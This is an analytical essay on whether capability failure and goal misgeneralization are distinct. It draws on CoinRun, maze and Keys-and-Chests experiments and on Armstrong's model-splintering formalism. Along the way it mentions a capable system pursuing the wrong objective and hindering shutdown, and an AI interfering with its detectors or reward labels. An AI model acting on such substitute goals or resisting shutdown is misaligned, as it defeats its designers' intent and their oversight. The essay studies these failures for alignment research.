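# Capability failure and goal failure when features split: does the distinction survive?

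## Two ways to fail in a new situation

Machine learning adjusts a system until it does well on a set of examples. The examples never cover everything the system will later meet, so its designers hope that its good performance will carry over to new situations. Researchers call this carrying over generalization. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have sorted failures of generalization into two kinds. In a *capability failure*, the system no longer acts competently in the new situation, as when a delivery robot falls over on its first icy pavement. In a *goal failure*, which most papers call goal misgeneralization, the system acts competently towards something other than what its designers wanted, as when the robot crosses the ice safely but leaves the parcel at last week's address.

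Most work on the distinction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical scores and changes its behaviour to score higher. The *reward function* is the rule that issues the scores. It takes a state of the environment, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number, written R: S × A × S → ℝ. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Training changes the policy, but the reward function stays outside the agent, which receives only the scores for situations that occur in training.

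Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define a *distribution shift* as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. After such a shift, a system can meet situations that were rare or absent in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can lead to failure. Training searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. If two functions both score well there but disagree on the new data, training scores alone don't determine which one training produces. That depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and on the method's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others. If training produces the function that does badly on the new data, the system misgeneralizes. This description doesn't yet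 refer to skills or goals, so it applies both to a function that behaves erratically and to one that steers smoothly to the wrong place.

### Robustness as two quantities

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues credit two 2019 texts as perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between capability failure and goal failure. One is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. The other is *2-D Robustness*, a short note by one of those co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik, on a framing that didn't fit naturally into the report. Mikulik described two ways a mesa-optimiser can score badly, outside its training distribution, on the objective its designers used. It may simply break, or it may robustly and competently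 achieve a different objective.

People usually treat robustness as one number, how far performance falls in unfamiliar situations, and assume that more of it is always better. Mikulik proposed two numbers, which he called something like "capabilities" and "alignment". Under his scheme, a system that keeps its capabilities but loses its alignment may be worse than one that loses both. Mikulik thought that for some systems people would prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A capable enough system pursuing the wrong objective might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

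The single number has a clear metric, which is performance on the designers' objective in training minus performance on it elsewhere. He acknowledged that he had no obvious way to measure either of his two axes, and he offered them as an intuitive framing that he found compelling.

In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Another suggested an image classifier's mistake, because a classifier contains no optimiser and so has no objective to get wrong. The first reader was unconvinced and asked why this was not a failure of objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third commenter conceded that there seemed to be no very principled way to divide capabilities from preferences, but defended the division anyway. He gave the example of robots that plan by search, using a reward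 function written by hand. Some do poorly in new surroundings because the search cannot find a good plan, even though the reward function has not changed. He thought calling that a wrong goal went too far. He added that people distinguish incompetence from bad intent in one another, and that researchers can often guess by experiment which they are looking at. The exchange covers much of the dispute, but its examples are sketchy, and experiments on trained agents offer fuller ones.

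### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents play levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns any reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program can generate any number of levels of widely varying difficulty, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of jumps.

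Langosco and colleagues used a later version of the game, in which the coin yields a reward of 10 and everything else yields 0. This reward function was exactly what the designers intended. The agents were neural networks that chose actions from the pixels on the screen. They were small by present standards, and a training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Each agent normally trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

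For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach and changed nothing else about the game. The agents in the main experiment had never seen such a level. An agent that had learned to go for the coin would have gone out of its way to get it, but these agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

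Two other groups reproduced the result. In the *coinrun videos* accompanying Shah and colleagues' replication, the agent dodges monsters, reaches the far end and stays there until the episode times out with zero reward. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score alone does not show that it ignores them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect a coin it could not see, and found that their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to the trained agent and obtained nearly the same average reward over 1,000 episodes as when the coin was visible. Armstrong and colleagues found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude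 program that cycled at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They thought it plausible that the gap of 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which keeps it alive long enough to bump into more coins. Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Together, the checks do not rule out a slight attraction to the coin, but they make it hard to believe that the agents were looking for it.

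The same game can also produce a capability failure. In the slides presenting their work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view of the screen they corrupted by changing the contrast. This agent fails because it can't make out the screen properly, and the coin's position is irrelevant.

### Counting the failures, and the 2% result

To find out how stubborn the behaviour was, Langosco and colleagues trained a further series of agents. Each one trained from the start on a mixture of levels, some with the coin at the end and some with the coin in a random place, and the share of random coins differed from agent to agent. The researchers then counted two outcomes:

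- A capability failure was a run in which the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. They counted these on the training environments, where the coin was typically at the end.
- A goal failure was a run in which the agent missed the coin and made its way to the end of the level. They counted these on the test levels, where the position of the coin was random.

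Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made goal failures much rarer, and larger shares helped further. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. In those levels, an agent that ran to the end and missed the coin earned nothing, so the scores gave some information about whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Shah and colleagues got a similar effect by scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, which produced an agent that went for coins anywhere.

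The 2% result shows only what agents learn when the distinguishing cases are in the training mixture from the start. The experiment did not test whether a fully trained agent that already runs past coins could be corrected as easily.

The two tallies come from different kinds of level, so we cannot tell from them what share of the failures in the new situation were capability failures. The sorting also depends on a list the researchers chose of outcomes an agent can achieve, which includes "reached the end of the level". Without that entry, a run that ends at the right-hand wall would count as a failure to get the coin, in the same column as the deaths.

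### What the claim asserts

The usual summary of CoinRun is that the agent's capabilities generalized and its goal did not. Informally, this amounts to three claims about the new situation. First, the agent does badly at the *intended goal*, which its designers wanted it to pursue both there and in training. Second, it visibly keeps abilities it had before. Third, it achieves some other goal nearly as well as anything could. This is its *behavioural goal*, the goal an observer attributes to it because that goal best explains its behaviour. Shah and colleagues require their own examples to meet all three conditions. They say explicitly that attributing a behavioural goal does not presuppose that the network represents the goal or that the agent desires it.

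Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. If it is not, they call the case a capability failure, however purposeful the agent's behavior looks.

It can be uncertain which behavioural goal to attribute to an agent. Langosco and colleagues write that the CoinRun behaviour "suggests" an agent that has learned to move right. They acknowledge that other goals might fit, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, though a further experiment favoured "move right" for the policy. They say it was enough for their purposes that some plausible goal other than the coin existed. They also gave a formal test for the distinction, which compares how well a goal-directed process and an undirected one predict the agent's path.

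People distinguish the two failures because they carry different risks. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues give a small example of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

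The term has since become standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use CoinRun to explain goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. They pair it with goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is already a poor proxy for what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same pairing and example. In both discussions, the contrast with capability failure, which the term was originally meant to mark, is less prominent.

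Other recent papers differ in how they use the term. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses "goal misgeneralization" to mean that a system has internalized a substitute goal, which persists without outside incentives. This is a claim about the system's internals, and it is much stronger than anything the behaviour of the CoinRun agents could establish. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) stays close to the 2022 usage and verifies that its agents' low scores come mainly from pursuing a substitute goal rather than from incapable play. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the definition but asks the broader question of whether knowing how an agent was trained allows one to predict how its learned behaviour will carry over, whether well or badly. It reports on agents trained in over 100 different ways, each tested in over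 250 unfamiliar environments.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a name for the condition that makes the coin case possible. Two objectives are *goal-environment ambiguous* on a set of situations if, in each of them, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" were essentially ambiguous in this way on every level of the original training. A reward function for reaching the end would have given reward at the same moments as the real one.

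This makes the example difficult, because the ambiguity does not obviously belong to the goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the division between choosing valid targets and being competent at reaching them as a sensible abstraction of behaviour, but adds that judging a target also takes competence, since the agent must understand whether and how it could reach it. An agent can also be good or bad at picking out a coin in an unfamiliar place. When Langosco and colleagues introduce the example, they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which sounds like a lack of skill. An agent that sees the coin but is indifferent to it would run past it just as an agent that cannot tell it from the scenery would.

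Armstrong's account of model splintering, which describes how concepts split in new environments, is relevant to this kind of case. If "coin" and "right-hand end" were a single concept in training, what makes the failure one of goal rather than skill?

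## How a concept splits when the model of the world gets richer

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "coin" and "right-hand end" were a single concept, but only in a description that didn't need to distinguish them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what happens to a concept when a more detailed description replaces the one it was made for. He calls the process model splintering, because properties that the old description treated as one become distinct in the new one. He wrote up a first formal version in August 2020, and his five-post sequence *Generalised models* develops the mathematics.

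The cases vary in difficulty. In AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong placed them on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has one trivial answer. At the other are changes of ontology, in which a new theory replaces the basic kinds of thing that the old one dealt with, and it can be quite unclear how to carry a concept across. His slides, *“Generalised” models*, give the example of a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia lasted, this person could serve all these loyalties at once. After it broke up, the loyalties conflicted, and the earlier commitment included no ranking of them.

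### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, the properties the model uses to describe things. Each feature has a name and a set of possible values. For example, "room empty?" can be true or false, and a temperature can be any positive number. A feature may also take several values or none, as white light has many frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model holds at least roughly. For Newtonian mechanics, E leaves out extreme speeds, energies and gravitational fields. Q is a probability distribution that connects the features. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that an environment in the set E₂ is also in the set E₁. In a model of an ideal gas, Q is the gas law, which fixes the temperature given the pressure, the volume and the amount of gas.

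The names in F are only labels. Temperature and the frequency of a beam of light both range over the positive numbers, so they are identical as sets of values. Q distinguishes them by relating temperature to pressure and volume. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a critique by a category theorist, notes that Q records what a model predicts but not how it makes those predictions. Two sets of equations with the same predictions therefore count as one model. The critic approved, since any explicit notation would restrict the kinds of model the formalism could cover.

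A richer model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, usually has more features, so one old environment corresponds to several new ones. For example, "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" becomes one litre of nitrogen, one litre of oxygen and so on. Armstrong tracks this with a map, q, from the richer environments to the old ones. Its domain, E*₀, need not be all of E*, and any environment outside E*₀ is a situation the old model couldn't describe. But q must reach every environment in E, so that the new model can describe whatever the old one could.

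To compare the two models' predictions, Armstrong translates the new probabilities into the old terms:

Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of richer environments that q sends into E₁. M* is a *refinement* of M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. In the gas example, the new feature is the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's own molecules. With this feature, Q* can use the van der Waals equations, which are more accurate than the ideal gas law and differ from gas to gas. The map q drops the new feature. Averaged over the gases, the new predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones, so the new model is a refinement.

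A refinement can also enlarge E without changing F. Armstrong's example is moving from a training environment to a more extensive test environment.

Many real changes of theory are messier, because the better model also exposes errors in the old one. Armstrong tried to cover these cases by replacing q with looser relations between the two sets of environments. He used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the transformations between them, although he wrote in *Generalised models as a category* that he was not fully convinced by it. He notes on his slides that features and improvements to Q fit poorly into the scheme. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* adds that nobody has yet determined which transitions between models the theory should allow. This limits what anyone can prove about model change in general, but it does not directly affect the definition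 of splitting, which uses only q.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main worked example uses two objects invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. They are the rube, a smooth red cube that stays dark at night, and the blegg, a furred blue egg that glows. Suppose the old model describes objects only by colour and texture, every object it covers is a rube or a blegg, and a reward function R counts the red ones. The richer model adds shape and glow.

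An *extension* of R, which Armstrong calls a refactoring, is a reward function R* on the new features that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

Counting red objects meets this condition. So does counting smooth objects, or cubes, or dark objects, because among rubes and bleggs these are all the same objects. Weighted mixtures work too. Let each feature be 1 if an object has it and 0 if not, and score the object by

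α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

A rube has all four features, so its score is α + β + γ + δ. A blegg has none and scores 0. Any mixture whose weights add up to 1 therefore extends R. The old cases fix only this sum, so three of the four weights are free.

Armstrong imagines an AI that has learned to classify rubes using one of the odder mixtures, cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red. The mixture's weights add up to 1, so the AI gets every training case right.

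| Object | Count red | Count smooth | cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, dark cube) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue, furred, glowing egg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A system that counted red objects would collect red, furred, glowing eggs, and one that maximised the mixture would get rid of them. The mixture also gives a blue, smooth, dark cube twice the score of a real rube.

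The backwards weight on red can stay harmless for a long time. If the AI can see only that an object is red, Q still links red to cube, smooth and dark, so the AI fills in those features, gets a score of 1 and treats the object as a rube. The weight starts to matter when the AI can see that a red object is not a cube.

R is a function that assigns scores to the old environments. On those environments, a rule about red and a rule about smooth assign the same scores, so they are two descriptions of the same function. R therefore does not establish that "count red" is the right extension. The designers may well have had colour in mind, but their intention is not part of R, and the old cases do not record it.

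### When extra features do no harm

Under Armstrong's preliminary definition, M* splits R if R has several extensions to M* that disagree on environments of non-zero probability. So a richer vocabulary alone does not split R. The new model may be able to describe a blue cube, but if it gives blue cubes a probability of zero, the extensions agree on every environment with non-zero probability.

Finer distinctions can be just as harmless. Suppose someone starts to distinguish red from reddish-purple and blue from bluish-purple. If every rube is red or reddish-purple and every blegg is blue or bluish-purple, the old count of red objects becomes a count of red and reddish-purple objects, and every extension gives the same total.

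The preliminary definition is too sensitive, though. Adding one red, furred, dark cube to a warehouse with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs splits R, because counting red objects includes the cube and counting smooth ones leaves it out. R splits no matter how unlikely anyone is to come across the cube.

R splits again even if the extra object is a rube exactly like the others. The rule "count every red object except that one" matches R on all the old cases, so it is an extension of R, but it disagrees with "count red" about the new rube. Running the original training for a few more seconds would also split R, since a rule can make an exception for those seconds too.

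Philosophers know the difficulty from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined afterwards to be blue.

### Natural extensions

To exclude such rules, Armstrong counts only *natural* extensions. R* is a natural extension of R if it meets three conditions:

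1. R* ≈ R∘q on E*₀, which means that it approximately reproduces the old scores on the old cases.
2. R* has a simple definition in terms of F* and R.
3. The features in F* themselves have simple definitions.

Without the third condition, anyone could rescue a gerrymandered rule by adding a gerrymandered feature. If "red but not that rube" were a basic term, counting the objects it applies to would be as simple as counting red ones.

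Under the full definition, M* splits R if R has no natural extension to M*, or if two of its natural extensions, R* and R*′, differ by more than a tolerable error (R* ≉ R*′). In a warehouse where colour and texture vary independently, "count red" and "count smooth" are equally simple and often disagree, so R splits. It would split even if a strict standard of simplicity excluded the odd mixture.

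The history of science offers examples of both branches. Armstrong said on AXRP that the everyday concept of temperature has two direct descendants, the quantity in modern physics and the feeling of heat or cold. But he said the ancient Greek concepts of air and fire have no real modern extension. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, disagreed. Filan still talks about air and fire, and he thought he and the Greeks would mostly agree about which things around him were air. Armstrong asked what happens to "earth", and whether the stuff on another planet is air. The disagreement is partly about E*, because Filan was thinking of things he runs into every day, and the old concept carries over well enough for those.

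### How much depends on "simple"

Armstrong admits that his definition is full of "weaselly terms". "Simply" might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, but he does not commit to this. The two approximate signs also require a choice of acceptable error, so he suggests speaking of degrees of naturalness and splitting. He adds that it makes a big difference which features are chosen, for example whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures", since a rule about keeping things normal is shorter when written using the second feature.

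A strict preference for simple rules can also exclude something people want. One reader described a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, so the correct rule has the same form as the gerrymandered one. A feature such as "on display" would make the exception easy to state, but whoever builds the model must already know that being on display matters.

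On AXRP, Filan tested the idea with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that regularly reaches a length nobody has seen before. Any preference could in principle flip at the next block. For example, someone might want a high bank balance until then and a low one afterwards. Armstrong agreed that splitting happens all the time in this sense. He would ignore such flips unless there was some hint of them, because a person who had that preference would show traces of it in speech or behaviour.

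Filan asked how a program would do the ignoring. Armstrong mentioned a penalty for complexity but did not want to rely on it too much. He pointed out that human values do not generally reverse without a reason, and that most people would say they don't want theirs to. He also suggested averaging over the candidates, since a preference that suddenly reversed would be no more likely than one that suddenly doubled, and the two would tend to cancel. Filan asked why the ordinary continuation and its reversal would not also cancel, leaving no preference at all. Armstrong replied that this was the problem of induction again. Filan said that induction can at least start from a prior, a set of initial probabilities for the competing hypotheses.

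Most of Armstrong's answers draw on knowledge of what people are like and what they want. That is reasonable, but it means the standard of naturalness comes partly from outside the formalism. Two observers with different ideas of a reasonable continuation could disagree about whether a concept has split. They would be unlikely to disagree about the blockchain, but they might disagree about red eggs.

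New data can narrow the choice. In Armstrong's example, each labelled image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A classifier could use hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to predict the label. If it then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, or the reverse, the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit". If it instead sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are different. The unlabelled images help to identify the rival extensions, but not which one the label was supposed to mean.

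### One test for facts and values

Armstrong extends this account from reward functions to every feature, so splitting is not limited to goals. For any feature and any set of its possible values, the indicator function is a reward function that gives 1 when the feature's value is in the set and 0 when it is not. A refinement splits the feature if it splits one of these indicator functions, and it splits the whole model if it splits at least one of the model's features.

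His example is total rest mass, a feature of Newtonian mechanics that special relativity splits in two. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of hot gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In special relativity, the box's rest mass is slightly greater than the sum of its parts' rest masses, because the energy of the moving molecules contributes to it. Someone who used to ask whether the total was above one kilogram must now choose between asking about the box's rest mass and asking about the sum. The example involves no goals, and the "reward" is just a way of writing yes and no as numbers.

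Honour can split in the same way. Armstrong lists several things people have meant by it, including reputation, chastity, a right to precedence, personal integrity and vengeance. People felt that honour was one well-defined thing where these mostly went together. When they separate, an indicator for "honourable" has several extensions, just as the indicator for "above one kilogram" does. The formalism therefore treats ambiguity about what a coin is the same way as ambiguity about what is worth having, so it can be used to argue against the distinction between capability failure and goal failure.

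Armstrong keeps separate names for the two. In later work with Rebecca Gorman, he reserved "value splintering" for cases where a goal, a preference or a reward function breaks down. He told AXRP that extending values is a subset of extending concepts, and that only the concepts closely related to human values need the effort. The difference thus lies in what someone uses the concept for, which is not part of the definitions of q and R*.

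### Whose model splits?

A trained system may never move from one model to another as the formalism describes. A commenter under Armstrong's post raised this objection using the example of a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into cats and dogs. Its F contains enough symbols to identify every possible picture, along with "cat" and "dog", and its Q gives the probability of "cat" for each picture. In training, all the cats are black and all the dogs are white, so the classifier learns to go by colour. Then it receives white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas. It has left its training distribution, but its F and Q have not changed.

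The commenter concluded that the link between distribution shift and splitting was weak. A distribution shift happens to a system, whereas splitting is a change a learning system makes to itself when it revises its model. In most systems, including most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes, and learning changes only the parameters that represent Q.

Armstrong asked why the difference was important, since the insights for dealing with one situation might apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because designers can guard against a shift by improving the system's surroundings or helping it notice that its situation is unfamiliar, but they have to change the learning system to prevent harmful revisions. The commenter agreed that once things have gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong said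 he was most interested in what the agent could do for itself at that point.

The commenter also proposed preventing splits by defining the reward only over features that every later model will keep, such as the readings of the system's own sensors. This avoids the ambiguity by choosing one extension in advance. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI's model contains both the real properties of rubes and bleggs and its detectors' reports of those properties. The two match throughout training but diverge if the AI can interfere with the detectors. A reward defined over sensor readings would never become ambiguous, but it would reward the reports rather than the properties themselves.

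The objection is correct about the classifier, which revises nothing, but the formalism can still describe the case because a refinement may keep F and enlarge E. Suppose the old environments are the training photographs and the new ones are all photographs of cats and dogs. The label "cat" can then mean either "has black fur" or "belongs to the cat species", and the two rules disagree about every white cat. Whether both rules are *natural* depends on the vocabulary. In terms of pixels, a rule about colour is short and a rule about species is extremely long, so there may be only one natural extension and no split. For an observer who has "species" as a basic term, both rules are simple, so the label splits.

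Whether a concept splits also depends on the route from the old model to the new one. Armstrong gives a case in which every red object in training is a cube and every blue one is an egg, while colour and shape vary independently in the wider world. If we first apply a colour-only model to the wider world, "count red" has one natural extension, because the model can describe only colour. When we then add shape, the rule still counts red objects, since the colour-only model had already given each red egg a score of 1. Neither step splits the concept. But if we go from the training model to the full model in a single step, "count red" and "count cubes" are both natural extensions, and they disagree. Armstrong advises looking for splits directly from a model of the training environment.

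Whether a concept splits depends only partly on the observer. Armstrong considers two agents that each model two of the four features, with none in common. One might see only colour and texture, and the other only shape and glow. They agree about every rube and blegg in training. If both then adopt the model with all four features, they will also agree about whether the old rule has a natural extension, because they share the same training cases and the same new model. If they adopt different richer models, they may disagree. Later discoveries can also split a concept that both thought safe. Suppose every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, but nobody had looked inside. If many rubes elsewhere turn out to contain vanadium, the old rule splits along a feature that was in nobody's model.

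Armstrong thinks it is important to know whether the concept has also split for the designers. If a robot flips a Lego block over when it should have placed it on top of another, people can see the error at once. Their concept was clear even if the training data was ambiguous, so more feedback from them would help. But people may have no settled answer to whether a being with no continuous experience can be happy, and feedback alone cannot supply one. CoinRun is like the Lego case. Its designers wanted the agent to get the coin wherever it was, and the two extensions were both plausible only to someone who knew nothing beyond the training levels.

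## The argument that both failures are the same kind of ambiguity

Armstrong's definition of splitting applies to any concept, whether a system uses it to find its way around or to decide where to go. It suggests an argument that capability failure and goal failure are one kind of failure with two names:

1. Training fixes a concept only on the cases it contains. If several features coincide in all those cases, the training data do not determine which of them the concept follows elsewhere.
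2. A system's skills and its goals both use concepts of this kind. An agent needs some concept of a coin to recognise one, and some concept of a coin to head for one.
3. A new situation separates the features.
4. The system follows one extension of the old concept, and the observer expected another.
5. The failure is therefore the same in both cases. "Skill" and "goal" only name the role that the observer gave the concept.

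These steps are a reconstruction, and Armstrong states only some of them. The core of his formalism is that training fixes a concept only where its features coincide, and new situations can separate those features. He comes close to premise 4 when he discusses CoinRun. He told AXRP that the agents "failed to extrapolate what the goals reasonably could be", and he and his colleagues describe an agent with an "underdefined goal" in their paper on the game.

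Armstrong leaves it mostly implicit that skills use such concepts too, but on AXRP he described a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in a system's model of the world. His example was an AI whose reward depended on pictures of people. At first, every smiling person was labelled "happy" and every unsmiling person "sad". Then the AI became able to change the labels, so it could produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". He said one could model this equally well as a gain in capabilities or in knowledge.

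He does not draw this conclusion himself. He has written that goal misgeneralization happens when the concepts an AI relies on start to splinter, and that at this level many alignment problems merge into one another. That claim is weaker than saying that a failure of skill is the same as a failure of goal. On AXRP he also discussed a prediction by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, that capabilities will at some point become much easier to generalize than values, which makes sense only if the two differ.

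### A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment in which training leaves this sort of choice open. The only reward in the maze was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time so the agent couldn't learn to go to a fixed position instead. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with two objects, a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent usually went for the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

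The same runs are successes for a designer who wanted yellow things. A designer who wanted only yellow lines would have little reason to call either choice a failure, since the test mazes contained no yellow line. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) had earlier described a version in which the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem. When it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always took the star. jbkjr and Langosco wrote that when a reward has no straightforward generalization, the agent's inductive biases determine how its objective carries over.

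Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to test whether agents like these had learned to seek yellow things. They began with a problem in the original set-up. The program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the runs behind the 89% figure, then, the agent probably could not see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore call the original result relatively weak.

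Poor visibility doesn't explain all of it. An agent with no preference might take whichever object it saw, and pick either with equal chance when it saw both or neither. At those rates of visibility, it would take the gem about 65% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze with a fixed size of five squares by five, in which both objects were visible, the colours were pure and there were no dead ends. Reaching either object ended the run. They could then measure preference, the share of runs in which the agent took a given object first, separately from competence, the number of steps it took to reach either one. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and an agent moving at random about 96. Because an agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other, they counted a share of 80% as a full preference.

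The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the sequence of levels it trains on. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, while several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

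This is puzzling in terms of colour and shape, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it happens because the agent receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a high value in the red and green grids and a low value in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either red or green. An agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can see both, and the line presumably attracts it because it has the familiar shape.

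To test the idea, the researchers replaced the textured backgrounds, whose colours were uneven, with plain black and trained 100 new agents. The results for red and green lines now looked much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, those with a preference split about evenly between the two, which suggests that the choice of grid was arbitrary. An agent's preference also predicted whether it would take a yellow gem over a red line. It explained 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), less than they had expected.

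Other results don't fit. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as if it had learned about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid carries any information about the line. They expected no misgeneralization and could not explain why the agents again split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem.

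The experiments directly support premise 1, because agents with the same kind of training and the same reward followed different extensions when only the seed changed. The experiments also give the conclusion some support. The researchers asked whether the agents preferred colour or shape, but much of the agents' behaviour depended on a feature that neither answer mentions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the seeming preference for shape comes from the colour channel through which an agent detects its target. Detecting things is normally a skill, so behaviour that looked like a preference when described in terms of colour and shape looks more like a capability when described in terms of colour channels.

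But the new vocabulary was more than an optional way of talking, because it explained the green line, which the old vocabulary could not, and it led to further tests that could have counted against it.

### Too many keys

Keys and Chests, a game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, raises a different difficulty. The agent moves around a maze of keys and chests and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests.

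The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys and was tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

With K keys and C chests, an agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. In training C = 2K, so the limit is K, and every key the agent picks up lets it open one more chest. In the test K = 2C, so the limit is C, and half the keys are useless. The features that split are therefore "a key" and "a key that will open something", which were the same in training but differ in the test.

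An agent might therefore hoard keys because it values them in themselves, or because it is trying to open chests and plans as if keys were still scarce. In the second case, the agent has the right goal but a bad plan. Langosco and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. That doesn't settle this case, because the agent could go wrong either by treating keys as the reward or by failing to work out that spare keys open nothing.

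In the 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco say they assigned the agent's goal by "applying the intentional stance", a philosopher's term for explaining what something does by crediting it with beliefs and aims. In a comment under the post, the user adamShimi asked whether one could describe the goal slightly differently, as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with this goal would eventually open every chest. Collecting the extra keys would only delay it, and Langosco and colleagues themselves note that doing so doesn't increase the total reward and lowers only the time-discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the test, so hoarding keys on its own barely meets the definition.

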